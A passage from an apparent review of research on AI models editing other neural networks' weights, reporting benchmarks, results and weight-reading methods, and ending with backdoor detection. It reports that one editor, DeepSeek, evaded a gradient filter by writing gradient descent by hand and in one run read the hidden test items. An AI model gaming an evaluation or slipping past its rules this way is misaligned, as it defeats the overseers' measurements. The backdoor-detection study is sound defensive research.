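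The editors also had more data than the sixteen pairs. In 34 of 69 runs they typed in their own extra pairs (median 72), and every one that Skianis and Likas could check was correct. Pooled by task and split, these pairs included a median of 46% of the test inputs hidden from the editors. When the fine-tuning data included the editors' extra pairs, minus any test items, LoRA rose to 90.7% and the rank-one version to 89.1%, level with the editors.

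The stricter rule mostly lowered accuracy on tasks where editors had relied on such additions. Fable lost 19 points on capitals and 17 on translation. GPT-6 Astra typed no pairs, but for the task of adding seven it had generated every input from 0 to 999 and computed the answers in code. Without these generated pairs, its accuracy on that task fell from 100% to 55%.

Two open-weight editors did much worse. GLM-5.2 averaged 5% because its edits fitted the sixteen pairs but hardly transferred to new ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 74%, but only one of its six edits was accurate, harmless and within the rules. For another edit, it wrote out gradient descent by hand, which the software's filter did not detect. In a run that Skianis and Likas discarded, DeepSeek opened the file defining the tasks and tested its edit on the hidden items.

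### Larger models and longer answers

On Qwen2.5-7B, six finished edits by Gemini averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA and 79.0% for rank-one fine-tuning. Most of the lead came from spelling tasks. To count the letters in a word, Gemini computed the length of every token in the vocabulary, wrote the lengths into the embeddings and used an attention head to add them up. Fine-tuning can't reliably learn that rule from sixteen examples.

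This edit changed 7.06 billion weights, nearly the whole model, so the small model's sparse edits are not typical of larger models. On a 14-billion-weight model, editing failed on the same task (16%). An unfinished edit for finding a word's last letter scored 99% on that model but raised perplexity from 4.8 to over 10,000.

Examples can also convey a way of answering. Skianis and Likas gave editors sixteen worked solutions to school maths problems without mentioning reasoning. The edits raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 40.8% to 59.1%, about the same as adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt (59.0%). Combining the edit with the phrase gave 58.4%, which suggests that they have much the same effect. One edit shifted the residual stream in nearly the same direction as the phrase did (cosine 0.95).

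### Why a new wording defeats the edit

When "Q:" and "A:" replaced "Input:" and "Output:", Fable's edits fell to 13%, while examples in the prompt still gave 89%. The key is the likely cause, because the units detected the prompt's format and distinguished little between tasks. In the working units, the median activation was 6.1 on the unit's own task, 4.0 on the five other tasks and 0.00 on ordinary text. Only 4 of 23 responded at least twice as strongly to their own task as to the others.

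The value seems less sensitive to small changes of wording. Todd and colleagues tested their vectors in 20 other prompt formats and got 40% accuracy, compared with 6% without the vector. Nadaf moved vectors between eight wordings for each of 12 tasks in six models. For the best tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, a vector from one wording lost less than ten points when used with another. These results somewhat overstate how well the vectors transfer, because Nadaf reports results only for the best layer and strength, and every wording contained a hint such as "antonym".

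*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that such vectors are effective mainly when taken from key tokens such as the final colon. An edit that supplies the vector at that token reproduces the effect of in-context examples, but it has to detect the right token without any examples in the prompt.

A larger change of format affects the value too. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when taken from open and multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, a vector for opposites taken from French prompts favoured French opposites, and one from multiple-choice prompts mostly favoured an opening bracket. Such a value would not work in every format, even with a perfect key.

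Skianis and Likas then showed GPT-6 Astra four wordings and told it that they would score its edits on all of them. Average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%, compared with 88% when the examples were in the prompt. Accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the median edit grew from about 546,000 weights to 8.7 million.

On five more wordings that Astra had not seen, these edits scored 20.9%, within the range of the fine-tuned models (17% to 30%). The model scored 79.9% when the prompt contained examples written in each new wording. The model computes a new vector for each format from examples in the prompt, whereas an edit stores one vector in advance.

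### Two tasks behind one key

A key that detects only the format should also disturb other tasks in that format. This probably explains how an edit of a few thousand weights can harm those tasks while perplexity stays the same. None of the 44 edits below 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, but ordinary text never activates their keys, so perplexity is a poor test for this kind of damage. Fine-tuning with LoRA also lowered scores on the other tasks by 12.6 points, almost as much as Gemini's edits did.

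The conflict is clearest when one model has to do two tasks. Skianis and Likas added together pairs of edits that had each worked alone. In nine of eleven cases, accuracy on one of the two tasks fell below 8%.

Editing in sequence also failed when the editor had no information about the first edit. After Gemini had edited the model to give opposites, its edit for capitals reduced accuracy on opposites from 90.5% to zero without changing any of the weights involved. The model now treated every query as a question about a country.

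Gemini did much better when told that an earlier edit existed and given its sixteen example pairs. It found the edit by comparing the weights with the original model. For opposites, it then rewrote the keys of 12 of the 13 units so that country names no longer activated them, left their values alone, and put capitals into 16 unused units. Its accuracy averaged 91.7% over three pairs of tasks, compared with 72.4% without this information. Fine-tuning on the example pairs from both tasks reached 84%. Understanding the earlier weights clearly helped here, although there was only one run for each pair of tasks.

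### Rules, lists and missing labels

In some runs, Skianis and Likas showed Gemini only a description of the task and the sixteen inputs without answers. In others, they showed it all the test inputs, also without answers. The table gives accuracy on 30 further items that Gemini did not see in either version.

| Task | Test inputs shown | Sixteen inputs shown |
|---|---|---|
| Adding seven | 100% | 100% |
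| Doubling | 100% | 98.9% |
| Past tense | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Capitals | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Opposites | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| English to French | 0% | 66.7% |

When Gemini could see the test inputs, every edit scored 100% on them. For arithmetic, it wrote circuits that work digit by digit and apply to any number of the same kind. These circuits also damaged the model. Each changed nearly ten million weights, and the one for adding seven raised perplexity to 752,686. For past tenses, Gemini combined a general direction with a list of irregular verbs. It stored capitals, opposites and translations one at a time, so the capitals edit did not cover countries missing from its list.

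The second column shows that capitals don't have to be stored this way. With only sixteen inputs, Gemini could not list the test answers. In the run on opposites where it wrote 64 pairs of its own, it used them to measure the in-context task vector and stored that vector instead. A vector of this kind makes the target recall capitals it already knows, including ones the editor never mentioned, without containing any capitals itself.

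Showing the test inputs did not always lead to a list, either. When Gemini received the inputs for opposites with no task description, it inferred the task and wrote an edit that scored 90% on unseen words. These results each come from a single run, as do those in the first column and those for translation and adding seven in the second.

The in-context task vector can retrieve only what the target model has already learned. A new prime minister's name is not in the weights, so an editor would have to store it as an individual fact, as ROME does.

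## Which behaviours change and which resist

The new prime minister example comes from IWIBench, which covers ten kinds of change to the same small model. These include storing a fact, giving a word a new meaning and keeping every answer to a certain length. All ten use the same tools and scoring, so the results allow a fairly direct comparison of behaviours.

### Thirty edits to one model

The target is Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion weights. For each task, von Csefalvay and colleagues gave the editor four tools, which read weights, write weights, run the target on prompts, and inspect its internal numbers on a fixed text. The editor could not compute gradients or run its own code, and could see at most 64 answers from the target. After it submitted its changes, they compared the edited and original models on new prompts. The reward was

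$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{e-b}{1-b}\right) \times r$$

where $b$ and $e$ are the shares of prompts answered as intended before and after the edit, and $r$ is the share of previously correct control answers that are still correct. Suppose Gemma gave the intended answer to one of three prompts before the edit and two afterwards, and kept 60 of 64 control answers. The gain is 0.5 and the reward 0.47.

Ten editors each attempted thirty tasks once, with three tasks for each kind of change. The editors were eight language models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest average reward, 0.46 at medium effort, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 0.44. The three open-weight models all scored below 0.06. The table gives the average reward by kind of change.

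| Change | Right before the edit | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol, three settings | Editors with any reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New meaning for a word | 3 of 9 | 0.44 | 0.83 to 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| New names for classes | 0 of 112 | 0.83 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 7 of 10 |
| Avoiding a word | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.99 | 7 of 10 |
| Updating a fact | 0 of 9 | 0.67 | 0.54 to 0.67 | 5 of 10 |
| Withholding a fact | 0 of 9 | 0.33 | 0.22 to 1.00 | 4 of 10 |
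| Resisting false suggestions | 98 of 192 | 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 9 of 10 |
| Default language | 0 of 9 | 0.64 | 0 to 0.22 | 4 of 10 |
| British or American terms | 0 of 4 | 0.33 | 0 to 0.33 | 3 of 10 |
| Answer length | 2 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| JSON by default | 0 of 192 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The easiest changes were new word meanings and new class names. In one task, "saffron" had to mean "cube". When asked how many flat faces a saffron has, Gemma answered 3 before the edit and 6 afterwards. In another task, Gemma had to answer "marble" whenever it would otherwise have classified a sentence as negative. GPT-6.1 Sol got all 112 class-name prompts right at every setting.

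Answer length hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra raised the number of suitable answers from two to three out of nine, while three other editors reduced it to zero. No editor made Gemma use JSON on any of the 192 test prompts.

The middle of the table is much less certain, because each editor had only one attempt at each task. One reward of 0.33 comes from a single right answer about British or American terms. GPT-6.1 Sol's reward for avoiding words went from 0.50 at low effort to 0.99 at medium and 0.67 at high, which looks like chance. Its success at withholding facts rose with effort, from two to six to nine out of nine. But its average over the other nine kinds of change fell from 0.45 to 0.39, although it used about 13 times as many reasoning tokens.

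The reward also penalises side effects close to the edit only lightly. Each task has 64 general controls on arithmetic, facts and copying, but only 76 controls count per task on average. If Gemma originally got all 64 right, an edit could ruin every answer on related topics and still keep 84% of its reward.

### The shared word matrix

All 273 of Astra's successful writes went to one matrix. It has a row $e_t$ for each token $t$, which Gemma uses twice. The row is the token's vector when the model reads it, and at the end it determines the token's score as the next word,

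$$z_t = e_t \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the final vector of the residual stream (after rescaling). To make Gemma give a new name, Astra measured the final vector $h_0$ at the point where the answer should start and added a small multiple of it to the row of the name's first token. The score becomes

$$z_t' = z_t + \varepsilon\,(h_0 \cdot h)$$

so the token gains in every context whose final vector resembles $h_0$. This is the overlap problem of the earlier fact edits again, now at the last step of the model.

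It also explains why editors often overshot. Suppose the edit adds 20 to the token's score at the start of the answer, and the final vector one token later has 60% of the full overlap with $h_0$. The token then gains 12 at the second position. If the correct second token was ahead by only 10, the model repeats the first token, which is probably how the strings of "Mark" arose in the Canadian task. Halving the edit reduces the gains to 10 and 6 and stops the repetition.

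Astra needed several such corrections to update Gemma's answer for the chief executive of Intel on 1 March 2026. Gemma first answered "Pat Gelsinger", who had left the post. After the first edit, Gemma repeated itself. A weaker edit gave "Lipman", which starts correctly but has a more familiar ending. Astra adjusted the continuation twice, getting "Lip-Lip Ling" and then the correct name, "Lip-Bu Tan". The edit also worked on two rewordings of the question. Astra noted in its final reply that the edit could affect answers about earlier Intel chief executives, since questions about them presumably lead to similar final vectors.

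Suppressing a word caused a different problem because the model had to output something else. When Astra lowered the scores of "doctor" and "teacher", Gemma began to answer "Doc" and "Teach". Astra then redirected those fragments towards full words, and the answers became "physician" and "Instructor". The edit passed both test prompts and left all 66 control answers unchanged. But Gemma answered the practice question "What is a common term for 'physician'?" with "physician", so an edit can suppress a word without producing a useful answer.

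This matrix is particularly well suited to introducing new class names. An editor can add part of the row for "negative" to the row for "marble", so that the score of "marble" rises whenever the score of "negative" does. Gemma still does the classification, so the new name also appears for sentences the editor has never seen. Giving a word a new meaning is nearly as simple. Copying the row for "cube" to "saffron" makes every later layer process "saffron" as "cube". But two tokens with identical rows always get identical scores, so Gemma can't favour one over the other in its output. Von Csefalvay and colleagues record a copying failure after one of GPT-6.1 Sol's saffron edits.

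### Why the JSON edit failed

In one JSON task, Gemma had to give a person's name as an object with the key "resident". Astra first strengthened the tokens that open such an object, but Gemma then produced repetitive nonsense. Astra fixed this with further edits based on contrasts between cases. Asked to "identify this person's name" in practice, Gemma replied `{"resident": "Owen Brooks"}`.

The test prompts used the wording "extract the person's name from this note" instead. Gemma found all 64 names but wrote none of them in JSON. It could evidently still do the task, but the edit had tied the JSON format to something in the old wording. The edits that Skianis and Likas studied had the same weakness when "Q:" and "A:" replaced the original labels.

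Single words are therefore easier to change than procedures, but the number of words doesn't fully explain the difference. Withholding a fact required Gemma to reply "I withhold that association", which takes several tokens, and GPT-6.1 Sol got Gemma to give this reply on all nine prompts at high effort. Changing "center" to "centre" rarely worked, even though it looks like a one-word edit, but four prompts are too few for a firm conclusion.

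A better explanation may be that an edit to the last matrix works if the final vector already distinguishes the cases that should change. It does so for a negative review, and probably for a question about the capital of Italy. It may not do so for "any request to extract information, however worded", which is a broader category, or for the right length of an answer, which depends on how much the model has written and what it still has to cover. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on the IWIBench edits.

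Edits to robot controllers fit the same pattern. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, the successful edits corrected how the controller interpreted particular words. Attempts to fix problems with changed images, recovery from mistakes or new tasks produced no confirmed repairs.

### What better tools might change

Some behaviours may have resisted change because Astra's tools were limited. When it had Python, Astra edited MLP units in two middle layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, but in IWIBench it could not run a regression or decompose a matrix. The limits on testing seem a less likely cause. Over the thirty tasks, Astra used 161 of its 240 permitted rounds of answers and 86 of its 120 inspections, though it may have run out on the hardest tasks.

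*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) gave the editor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, more freedom. DeepSeek could analyse all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its own code, study hundreds of solved differential equations and test up to 50 edits. The goal was to raise Qwen's BLEU score, which measured how closely its written answers matched reference answers. Before the edits, Qwen solved about 90% of two types of equation but often wrote the formulas differently from the references.

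The editor changed at most 0.0084% of the weights and raised BLEU by 24% to 32% on second-order equations and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 on equations with polynomials. The share of correct solutions stayed the same, so the edits changed only the notation. Conventions of this kind resisted editing in IWIBench, but here the new notation carried over to hundreds of new equations. However, every prompt used the same instructions, as in the practice stage of the JSON task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new notation would persist if the instructions were reworded.

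The same approach also changed the substance of answers. Edits raised Qwen's F1 score for sorting short comments into seven emotions from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45 on the test set. Koltcov and colleagues then computed a classifier with a standard regression, wrote it into rows the agent had selected, and got 0.42. Qwen's internal vectors therefore already held most of the information about emotions, and the edit connected it to the right words. This took 2,100 labelled comments, far more data than an IWIBench editor had.

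### Repairing, writing and compressing networks

IWIBench covers small changes to one language model. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. The tasks fall into five groups: reading weights, repairing faults, recognising impossible edits, writing networks from nothing, and compressing networks without data. Software monitored every calculation with the weights and flagged attempts to use gradients or hidden forward passes. It also rearranged the targets' weights without changing what they compute, so that an editor could not rely on remembered positions. The score was

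$$S^+ \cdot e^{-\alpha D} \cdot (1 - 0.1\,u)\cdot(1 - 0.1\,c)$$

where $S^+$ is the success on the task (for a repair, the share of the possible improvement), $D$ is the loss on other abilities, and $u$ and $c$ are the shares of the edit and computing budgets used. With $\alpha$ at about 2.23, a 10% loss elsewhere costs a fifth of the score. A repair that achieves half the possible improvement, with that loss and half of each budget, scores 0.36.

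| Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (10) | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Repairing (13) | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 tasks) | 0.19 |
| Recognising impossible edits (5) | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Writing (6) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Compressing (8) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Writing a small network for a known game was much easier than repairing a language model. No editor's repair of a language model came close to one fitted with gradients. Four of the repair tasks involved reasoning loops. Opus scored above zero on three of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored zero on all four. GPT-6.1 Sol did not attempt these tasks, so its average for repairs is not comparable with the others.

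Strong and weak editors compressed models equally poorly, probably because they had no data. Koltcov and colleagues' agent, which had equations to test on, removed 12.5% to 15% of the MLP units from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and lowered average BLEU by at most 0.01.

These scores are rough. Each editor made one or two attempts per task, and Marasini and colleagues gave zero to every run the software flagged, including 11 of Opus's 77, without reviewing any of them. For half the tasks, the only known solution uses information the editors did not have, such as gradients.

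The three Claude models recognised impossible edits no better than random guessing. But labelling these edits impossible assumes that an edit can't work if it needs knowledge the target model never had. Barry (2026) reports in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that the MIT group had drawn a similar conclusion from its failure with Gemma 3 270M. Two other sets of experiments suggest that this rule is too strict.

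### Installing abilities with a program

In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write a program that computes an edit, $W' = p(W, I)$, from a network's weights $W$ and information $I$ about the task. Claude could check up to eight versions, and the researchers kept the best of those that did almost no harm to the network's existing behaviour. The sessions on the smaller networks cost \$5 to \$13 each.

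One target network translated commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Its training data included "jump" only as a single command, and it failed on every combination that included the word. Given the grammar, Claude's program set the input vector for "jump" to the average of the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run", and wrote a new output row for the jumping action. These edits changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the combinations to 99.8%. The output change alone raised it to 26.9%, and the input change alone left it at 0%.

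The network could already combine commands, so the edit made an existing ability available to a new word. Another target network, which moved around a simulated room, needed a little more because it could go to a named object but never picked one up. From eight demonstrations, Claude's program made "pick up" use what the network had learned about "go to", and turned unused units into a detector that triggered the pickup action when the right object was in front. Success rose from 0% to 98.4%. A rule that Li and colleagues reconstructed from the edit correctly predicted success or failure in all 2,000 episodes they checked.

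For a small image classifier, the task was to cope with noisy pictures. Noise moved the network's internal vectors in a consistent direction $d$, and the program used pairs of nearly idle MLP units to detect the shift:

$$g(z) = \mathrm{GELU}\big(k(d\cdot z - t)\big) - \mathrm{GELU}\big(k(d\cdot z - t) - K\big)$$

GELU is a smooth function that is near zero for clearly negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The difference is therefore close to zero below the threshold $t$, then rises and levels off at $K$. The outgoing weights subtract the average shift. The main detector was active on 99.5% of noisy image patches and 0.5% of clean ones.

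Accuracy on noisy images rose by 32.7 points, and removing the detectors eliminated the gain. With the same 64 noisy and 64 clean images and the same limit on harm to clean images, the best of eight fine-tuning methods reached a net gain of 22.8 points. With 4,096 images of each kind, fine-tuning did as well. On ResNet-18, a standard classifier with 1,000 classes, four programs also beat fine-tuning under these conditions. Here again the network already had the ability, since it could classify clean images and the program removed the disturbance.

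Li and colleagues also tried two cases where they had found nothing suitable in the network to build on. The first was a new operation on sequences of symbols, which Claude's program stored as a lookup table. The table was perfect on sequences of up to eight symbols and 92.8% accurate on longer ones. When the new operation was combined with one the network could already perform, it worked only 6.0% of the time, whereas fine-tuning on examples generated from the same rule reached 100%. The second case was five new classes of images that the network's features did not separate. The edited network recognised them 17.2% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a simple standard method. Each case comes from one session, but together they suggest that an edit can add a new component more easily than it can make the rest of the network use it.

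### Building on earlier edits

The programs transferred to other networks much better than the weight changes they produced. Li and colleagues ran ten programs on five separately trained copies of the small classifier, where the programs kept 83% to 110% of their original gains on average. Adding the original weight changes to those copies gained nothing, because the units were arranged differently in each copy. The programs instead select units and thresholds using measurements of the new network.

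Claude could also make further edits to a network that had already been edited. When applied after the noise edit, six programs for low-contrast images raised accuracy on those images by 5.2 to 14.5 points and changed accuracy on noisy images by at most 0.23 points. Claude had the earlier program and could check whether the noise correction still worked.

After the noise edit, Li and colleagues ran a contrast program written for the original network, and about 1,200 of 4,000 noisy test images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly. Most of this damage occurred because the program overwrote units that were idle on clean images, including the two that detected noise.

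### Abilities the model did not have

None of the *WeightCode* targets was a pretrained language model. For language models, the best evidence of an added ability comes from *Don't Train It, Write It*, which tested whether the model already had the ability before editing it. The task was to track who holds which object after a series of swaps. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored within five percentage points of chance whether it answered directly, reasoned in writing, or was given an explanation of the algorithm in the prompt. After Claude Code added attention heads and MLP units to the model, accuracy was about 99% with three, five or seven objects.

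The unedited model also lacked the ability to multiply, solving 0.3% of the longer problems with written reasoning. With the added circuits, it solved every test problem with numbers of up to 20 digits, although Claude Code could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits. LoRA, trained on as many examples as Claude Code could have run, reached 1.3% on the longer problems.

By the test used earlier for Qwen's looping, these abilities were new, because the model had failed under every condition tried. On another of the six reasoning tasks, the edit was closer to releasing an existing ability. Unedited Qwen identified who was lying in a chain of statements 84% of the time when it reasoned in writing, but only 52% when it answered immediately. The edit raised the accuracy of its immediate answers to 100%.

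Together, the modules improved Qwen's scores on only those six tasks, but this raised its average on 24 reasoning tests from 20.0 to 41.1. A model from the same family with almost five times as many weights averaged 35.0.

The result shows that one language model can write a missing ability into another model, but not that it can do so by changing existing weights. A typical multiplication module added 100 attention heads and several thousand MLP units. For multiplication and object tracking, Claude Code also had a manual of designs that had worked in earlier sessions. Claude Code designed the circuits itself for two tasks that Qwen could already do fairly well when it reasoned in writing.

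Wording was a problem here too, with an early tracking module scoring only 25% to 31% on sentences with a different structure. Later sessions had a manual describing the kinds of rewording to expect, and 29 of the 35 modules for reasoning tasks then kept perfect accuracy on new examples of those kinds.

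## What can be read from the weights alone

Nearly every editor described so far ran the target model to measure an internal vector, collect statistics or test a draft edit. An editor without data or forward passes has to work out what a group of weights does from their values alone. Researchers can translate some of these values into words, but the translations are reliable mainly near the model's output.

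### Translating weights into words

An MLP unit adds its value $v$ to the residual stream, which the output matrix $U$ later turns into token scores. An editor can skip the layers in between and compute

$$z = Uv$$

The largest entries of $z$ belong to the tokens that the unit would promote most if its value went straight to the output. Geva and colleagues tested this vocabulary projection on values. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar, Geva and colleagues extended it to keys and attention matrices, mostly in GPT-2 medium. They read a key by comparing it with each token's vector, which shows roughly how strongly that token would activate the unit.

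An editor can use this to search for units by topic. Dar and colleagues averaged the vectors for "cm", "kg" and "inches", ranked the values in all MLPs by their overlap with the average, and found units concerned with measurement. They also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on film reviews and translated the changes in its weights into words. Many of the changes corresponded to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". They chose their examples of matching keys and values from the roughly 5% of units whose key and value share at least 15 of their top 100 words, so those examples are less representative.

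The projection ignores everything that later layers do to the vector. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured how much this matters in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They added directions that the MLPs write to, one at a time, to the residual stream while the model processed short texts, and compared the actual change in token scores with the change the projection predicted. The rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 for the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 for the seven layers before the last, and 0.91 for the last.

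Even in the last layer, the projection can miss a unit's effect completely. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied units whose values are unusually long but point in directions that $U$ almost ignores. By their projections, these units do nearly nothing. But the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before it applies $U$. If $h$ is the rest of the stream and $n$ is the unit's contribution, at right angles to $h$, the scores are proportional to

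$$\frac{U(h+n)}{\|h+n\|} \approx \frac{Uh}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2+\|n\|^2}}$$

A long $n$ therefore shrinks every score. If it halves them, a token that led the only other candidate by 2 now leads by 1, and its probability falls from 88% to 73%. The model gives the same answer with less confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found such units in several model families with up to 7 billion weights. Deleting these units because they seem idle would damage the model's calibration.

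A more common problem is that a unit's top words have no common theme, because most units are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split such a unit into simpler directions. They noticed that a direction with a clear theme gives extreme scores to a few tokens and ordinary scores to the rest, a pattern that a statistic called kurtosis measures. For a weight vector $w$, their method, ROTATE, looks for a nearby vector $v$ that minimises

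$$-\lambda \log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(Uv)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. The search uses gradient descent only on $v$ and requires no text or forward passes.

To test the directions, a language model described each one and wrote sentences that did and didn't fit the description. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, 71% and 58% of the descriptions were faithful, meaning the fitting sentences activated the unit significantly more than the others. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 46% and 47%, and chance was around 20%. Repeatedly reading off the top tokens and hiding them did no better than chance. ROTATE clearly improves on that method, but its descriptions did not come from the weights alone, because the language model that wrote them was also given the passages that best matched each direction, taken from a collection of 2 million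 tokens.

### Splitting a matrix into directions

Singular value decomposition gives an editor units that do not depend on individual neurons. Each piece $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ of a matrix resembles an MLP unit, with $v_i$ as its key and $u_i$ as its value. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats each piece of GPT-2's MLP matrices as a detector paired with an effector. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the decomposition to the output matrix of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and finds separate directions for grammatical structure and software engineering vocabulary.

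But these directions are partly arbitrary. If two pieces have the same strength, rotating both pairs of directions together gives an equally valid decomposition. When the strengths are close but not equal, a tiny change to the matrix can mix the directions.

A matrix's singular vectors also depend on how each unit is scaled, which is arbitrary. In a gated MLP, an editor can multiply a unit's incoming vector outside the gate by ten and divide its value, a column of the MLP's second matrix, by ten without changing any output. The shorter column changes the second matrix's singular vectors. Han and colleagues list a similar rescaling for networks with batch normalisation. To correct for the arbitrary scaling, the editor would need to know how strongly each unit usually fires, which depends on the inputs.

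A direction's strength in a weight matrix can be a poor guide to its importance when the model runs. In layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, Manvi and Tajreen found that the MLP's strongest singular directions each carried, on average, only 1.6 percentage points more of its actual output than a random direction did. When they decomposed the matrix in blocks of columns, the difference rose to 10.7 points. Two of the seven kinds of matrix passed the tests only after the researchers added measurements from running the model on Wikipedia text, such as the average activity of the gates.

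### Multiplying matrices along a path

An attention head reads from one token with a value matrix $W_V$ and writes to another with an output matrix $W_O$. The product of the two is easier to interpret than either alone, partly because any rescaling between them cancels out. If the columns of $E$ are the token vectors, the entries of

$$E^\top W_V W_O E$$

show how much the head would promote each token when it attends to each other token. A head that supplied capitals would have a large entry for "France" and "Paris". Dar and colleagues inspected a selection of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium and found some that specialised in gender, geography or spelling.

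*From Weights to Concepts*, by Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence that such a reading can guide an edit without data. They worked on CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space. They multiplied the two matrices of each head, took the singular vectors of the product, and compared the output directions with the vectors of phrases from a dictionary of concepts. Using only the nearest phrase might label a direction for "a red apple" as just "red" or "apple", so they described each direction as a sum of several related phrases. The phrases for one direction were shades of red, and those for another were winter scenes.

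The edits were tested on pictures of birds in front of the wrong backgrounds, such as a waterbird on land. A language model picked the directions whose descriptions concerned backgrounds, and a program set their strengths to zero. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while setting the same number of random directions to zero lowered it to 45.1%.

The same method barely changed how CLIP handled violence and nudity. For unsafe text queries, the edited model found the matching safe image 29.5% of the time, compared with 29.3% before the edit and 46.3% for a model trained for this purpose. Gentile and colleagues analysed only attention heads in the last four of 24 layers, so the relevant information may be elsewhere in the model.

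Longer paths are much harder to multiply out, because they pass through MLPs. Suppose an MLP has one input $x$ and two units with incoming weights 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Each unit turns negative numbers into zero, so the layer outputs $|x|$. Multiplying the matrices gives $1 \cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot 1 = 0$, which would mean that the layer ignores its input. The correct product includes only the active unit, so it is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. With thousands of units, there is a different product for every pattern of active units, and the weights do not show which patterns are common.

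### Ahmed's audit of a language model as reader

A language model might explain a whole network by combining such calculations with its own knowledge. Ahmed tested this in November 2026 by giving Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers as text, rounded to three decimal places. Each network had about 125,000 weights. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks, and the prompts did not name the datasets or the classes.

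Claude's local calculations were mostly accurate. For example, it correctly inferred that one network had trained for about three steps. Batch normalisation stores a running variance for each channel, which starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each training step, and this network's values were near $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

Claude also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals, and Claude found this split in the weights of the output layer. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't change how the network processes images. Claude found the split in its new place but still named the classes in the standard order. It mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse, and it was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it interpreted.

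Claude did no better with a satellite-image network that was 99.57% accurate. It said with 70% confidence that the network's data was CIFAR-10 animal photographs. It correctly linked a feature for dark green to output 4, but called that output "frog" when it was "trees". It also mistook three networks trained on fast-food pictures for CIFAR-10 networks.

Claude's familiarity with common datasets can't explain all of its answers. The prompt described the input to a network trained on Japanese characters as colour, but Claude recognised that the network processed greyscale strokes, though it mistook their source for the better-known MNIST digits. Claude reported that it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. To learn from the weights that output 4 means trees, it would have had to trace through all the layers which patterns of pixels raise that output.

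Most of these results come from single runs, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. Ahmed also tested a different model from the MIT group's GPT-6 Astra and did not test editing, so the audit doesn't refute their results. But it is a reason for caution about the games Astra recognised from weights, because the prompt in that experiment stated what each input channel represented.

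### Models trained to read weights

Training a language model for the task gives better results, though so far only on very small networks. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to take the weights of one-layer transformers as input. Each transformer had about 2,000 weights, not counting its token vectors.

Kabra and colleagues first trained the reader to predict a target's output for a given input. When the reader had to calculate a whole MLP block in one pass, accuracy stayed at 45%, which a classifier can reach by ignoring the MLP's weights. Accuracy reached 99% on new targets only when they split the calculation into five passes, each multiplying a vector by a matrix, and left all other steps to ordinary code. This shows that a language model can learn to use weights as numbers, but the procedure is a slow forward pass and still needs an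 input.

They then trained a reader to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether a network has dead units. The roughly 4,400 training networks included many with deliberate but harmless faults. None had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer. They tested whether the reader's answers would still reveal backdoors. The table compares the reader with a hand-made statistic on the attention weights. It gives the probability that a backdoored network looked more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

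| Backdoor | Trained reader | Hand-made statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first token | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Same, trained to evade detectors | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Same, but much weaker | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger at the last token | 0.74 | 0.52 |

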